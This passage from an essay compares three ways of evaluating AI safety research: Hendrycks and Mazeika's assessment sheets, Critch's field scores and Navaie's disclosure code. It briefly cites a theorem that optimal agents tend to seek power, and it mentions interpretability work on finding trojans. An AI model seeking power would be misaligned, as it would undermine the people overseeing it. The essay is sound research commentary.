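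Critch published the reasons for the low robustness score, so Christiano could trace it to an assumption about how companies choose release dates. Critch also disclosed a conflict of interest next to two of the papers recommended under agent foundations, because Critch had written or co-written both. The forecasts for 2030 are specific enough that they could later look wrong, although Critch would presumably have to decide how much progress counts as enough.

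Openness doesn't make the scores accurate, and Critch left the disputed ones unchanged. A single number can also mislead. Raemon, who curated the post for the forum, was surprised that the 3 for agent foundations meant a mixture of large benefits and large dangers rather than just a small benefit. Raemon wasn't sure Critch was right, but valued the post mainly as a senior researcher's account of which fields are promising. So reputation still affected whose scores people wanted to read, even though anyone could dispute them.

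### Disclosure in place of reputation

Navaie wants readers to be able to check a safety claim without having to trust the people who make it. The 2026 paper proposes a code of eight principles, and reviewers give a paper 0 (absent), 1 (partial) or 2 (met) for each. Its main demands are that researchers disclose:

- their hypotheses and analysis plan, registered in advance, together with code, data and evaluation tools;
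- failed and null results;
- funding, conflicts of interest, and any access to models or computing power that an outside team wouldn't have;
- their assumptions, the known gaps in the evidence and the ways the conclusion could turn out to be wrong;
- what the result does and doesn't imply for people making decisions.

Researchers have more duties when the stakes are higher. Those doing early conceptual work only have to label conjectures, keep a simple list of uncertainties and declare conflicts of interest. If a paper claims that a method reduces catastrophic failures, an independent team should repeat the work or try to make the method fail. Researchers may withhold dangerous or commercially sensitive material, for example by showing it only to vetted testers. In that case a review committee, normally with an outside expert, publicly records what kind of material they withheld and when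 the committee will reconsider the decision.

Disclosing special access would do a lot to reduce reliance on reputation. If a company reports that its model refuses 99% of requests for help with biological weapons, but only its own staff can run the test, readers have to take the company's word for it. Navaie's code would require the paper to disclose this restriction, and the paper couldn't get full marks for verification until an outside team had a real chance to check the result. Under the scoring guide, reviewers may also consider only the paper and the material it links to. They may not infer good practice from the authors' reputation, and they must give the lower score when the evidence is unclear.

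Navaie tried the guide on eight influential papers, including OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. Adding up the average scores for the eight principles gives these totals out of 16:

| Subject | Papers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 1 | 5.0 |
| Robustness | 1 | 5.0 |
| RLHF and preference learning | 4 | 4.0 |
| Red-teaming and safety evaluation | 2 | 3.5 |

Every group, including the well-known ones, scored zero for full reporting and for its treatment of uncertainty. But one person did most of the scoring, and a second person checked only three papers, agreeing on 83% of the scores.

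The proposal is also inconsistent in places. Navaie writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group, but the published averages are between 0.75 and 1 in three of the four groups. The eighth principle is about separating speculation from fact in the list of principles but about helping institutions make decisions in the scoring guide, so reviewers would need to know which version to apply.

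A larger limitation is that the code measures how well researchers support their claims, not whether their subject is safety. A careful paper on making chatbots faster could score 16 out of 16. The code would still help with OpenAI's process supervision paper, because OpenAI would have to measure the alignment benefit or label it a conjecture.

### Theory, interpretability and famous authors

The three proposals would treat the same paper quite differently.

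| | Hendrycks and Mazeika | Critch | Navaie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | The paper's authors | One expert, with public comments | Reviewers, and independent testers for major claims |
| Evidence needed | Two measurements, or arguments on the sheet | Reasons, but no data | Records, data and attempts to break the result |
| Can theory pass? | Yes, by argument | Agent foundations scores 3/10 | Yes, with light duties for early work |
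| Can interpretability pass? | Yes, with a metric or an argument | Scores 8/10 | Yes, but the one paper tested got 5/16 |
| Could a famous author get a weak paper through? | Yes, if nobody challenges the answers | Yes, if the area scores well | Less easily, but good paperwork could hide weak work |

Hendrycks and Mazeika are sceptical of abstract theory because it lacks quick experiments to weed out bad ideas, and because complex systems fail in ways that nobody can predict on paper. They still approve of a theoretical paper in one of their completed sheets. The paper proves that optimal agents tend to seek power under certain assumptions, and they conclude that it improves the balance between safety and capabilities because it has no effect on capabilities and strengthens the case for taking power-seeking seriously. A useless theorem would also have no effect on capabilities, so the verdict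 depends on the argument about benefits, which readers may well accept more readily from a respected author.

Interpretability papers are similarly hard to judge when they explain part of a model without improving any safety score. They are easier to judge when the work has a practical test, such as finding a trojan. Critch avoids the problem by giving the whole area 8 out of 10, but this doesn't help a funder tell a good interpretability paper from a bad one. Critch scored areas rather than people, partly to avoid publicly judging individuals. This prevents favouritism between authors in the same area, but a weak paper in a favoured area still benefits from the area's high score.

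Navaie's code is the hardest of the three to pass on reputation alone, but Navaie acknowledges that well-funded organisations might pass by producing convincing paperwork with little substance. To counter this, Navaie proposes random audits and a lottery to decide which claims outsiders must test. The extra work could also shut out small groups, so Navaie wants funders to pay for replication and computing time. Swapping author names could show whether reviewers who use the scoring guide still favour famous ones.

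Navaie presents the code as a proposal that still needs a proper trial, and doesn't expect companies to adopt it alone, since they would take on extra work while their competitors saved time. Navaie suggests that conferences require it for major safety claims and that funders spend 5–10% of their safety research budgets on attempts to refute prominent results. Hendrycks and Mazeika published a blank template for their sheet along with the five examples, and the recommendations in *Safetywashing* include their central idea. Hendrycks worked on both papers, so this isn't independent adoption. Critch's scores had at least one practical use soon after publication. A commenter had suggested interpretability to a friend who asked what to study for a PhD in order to help with existential safety, and now planned to send the friend to Critch's post.
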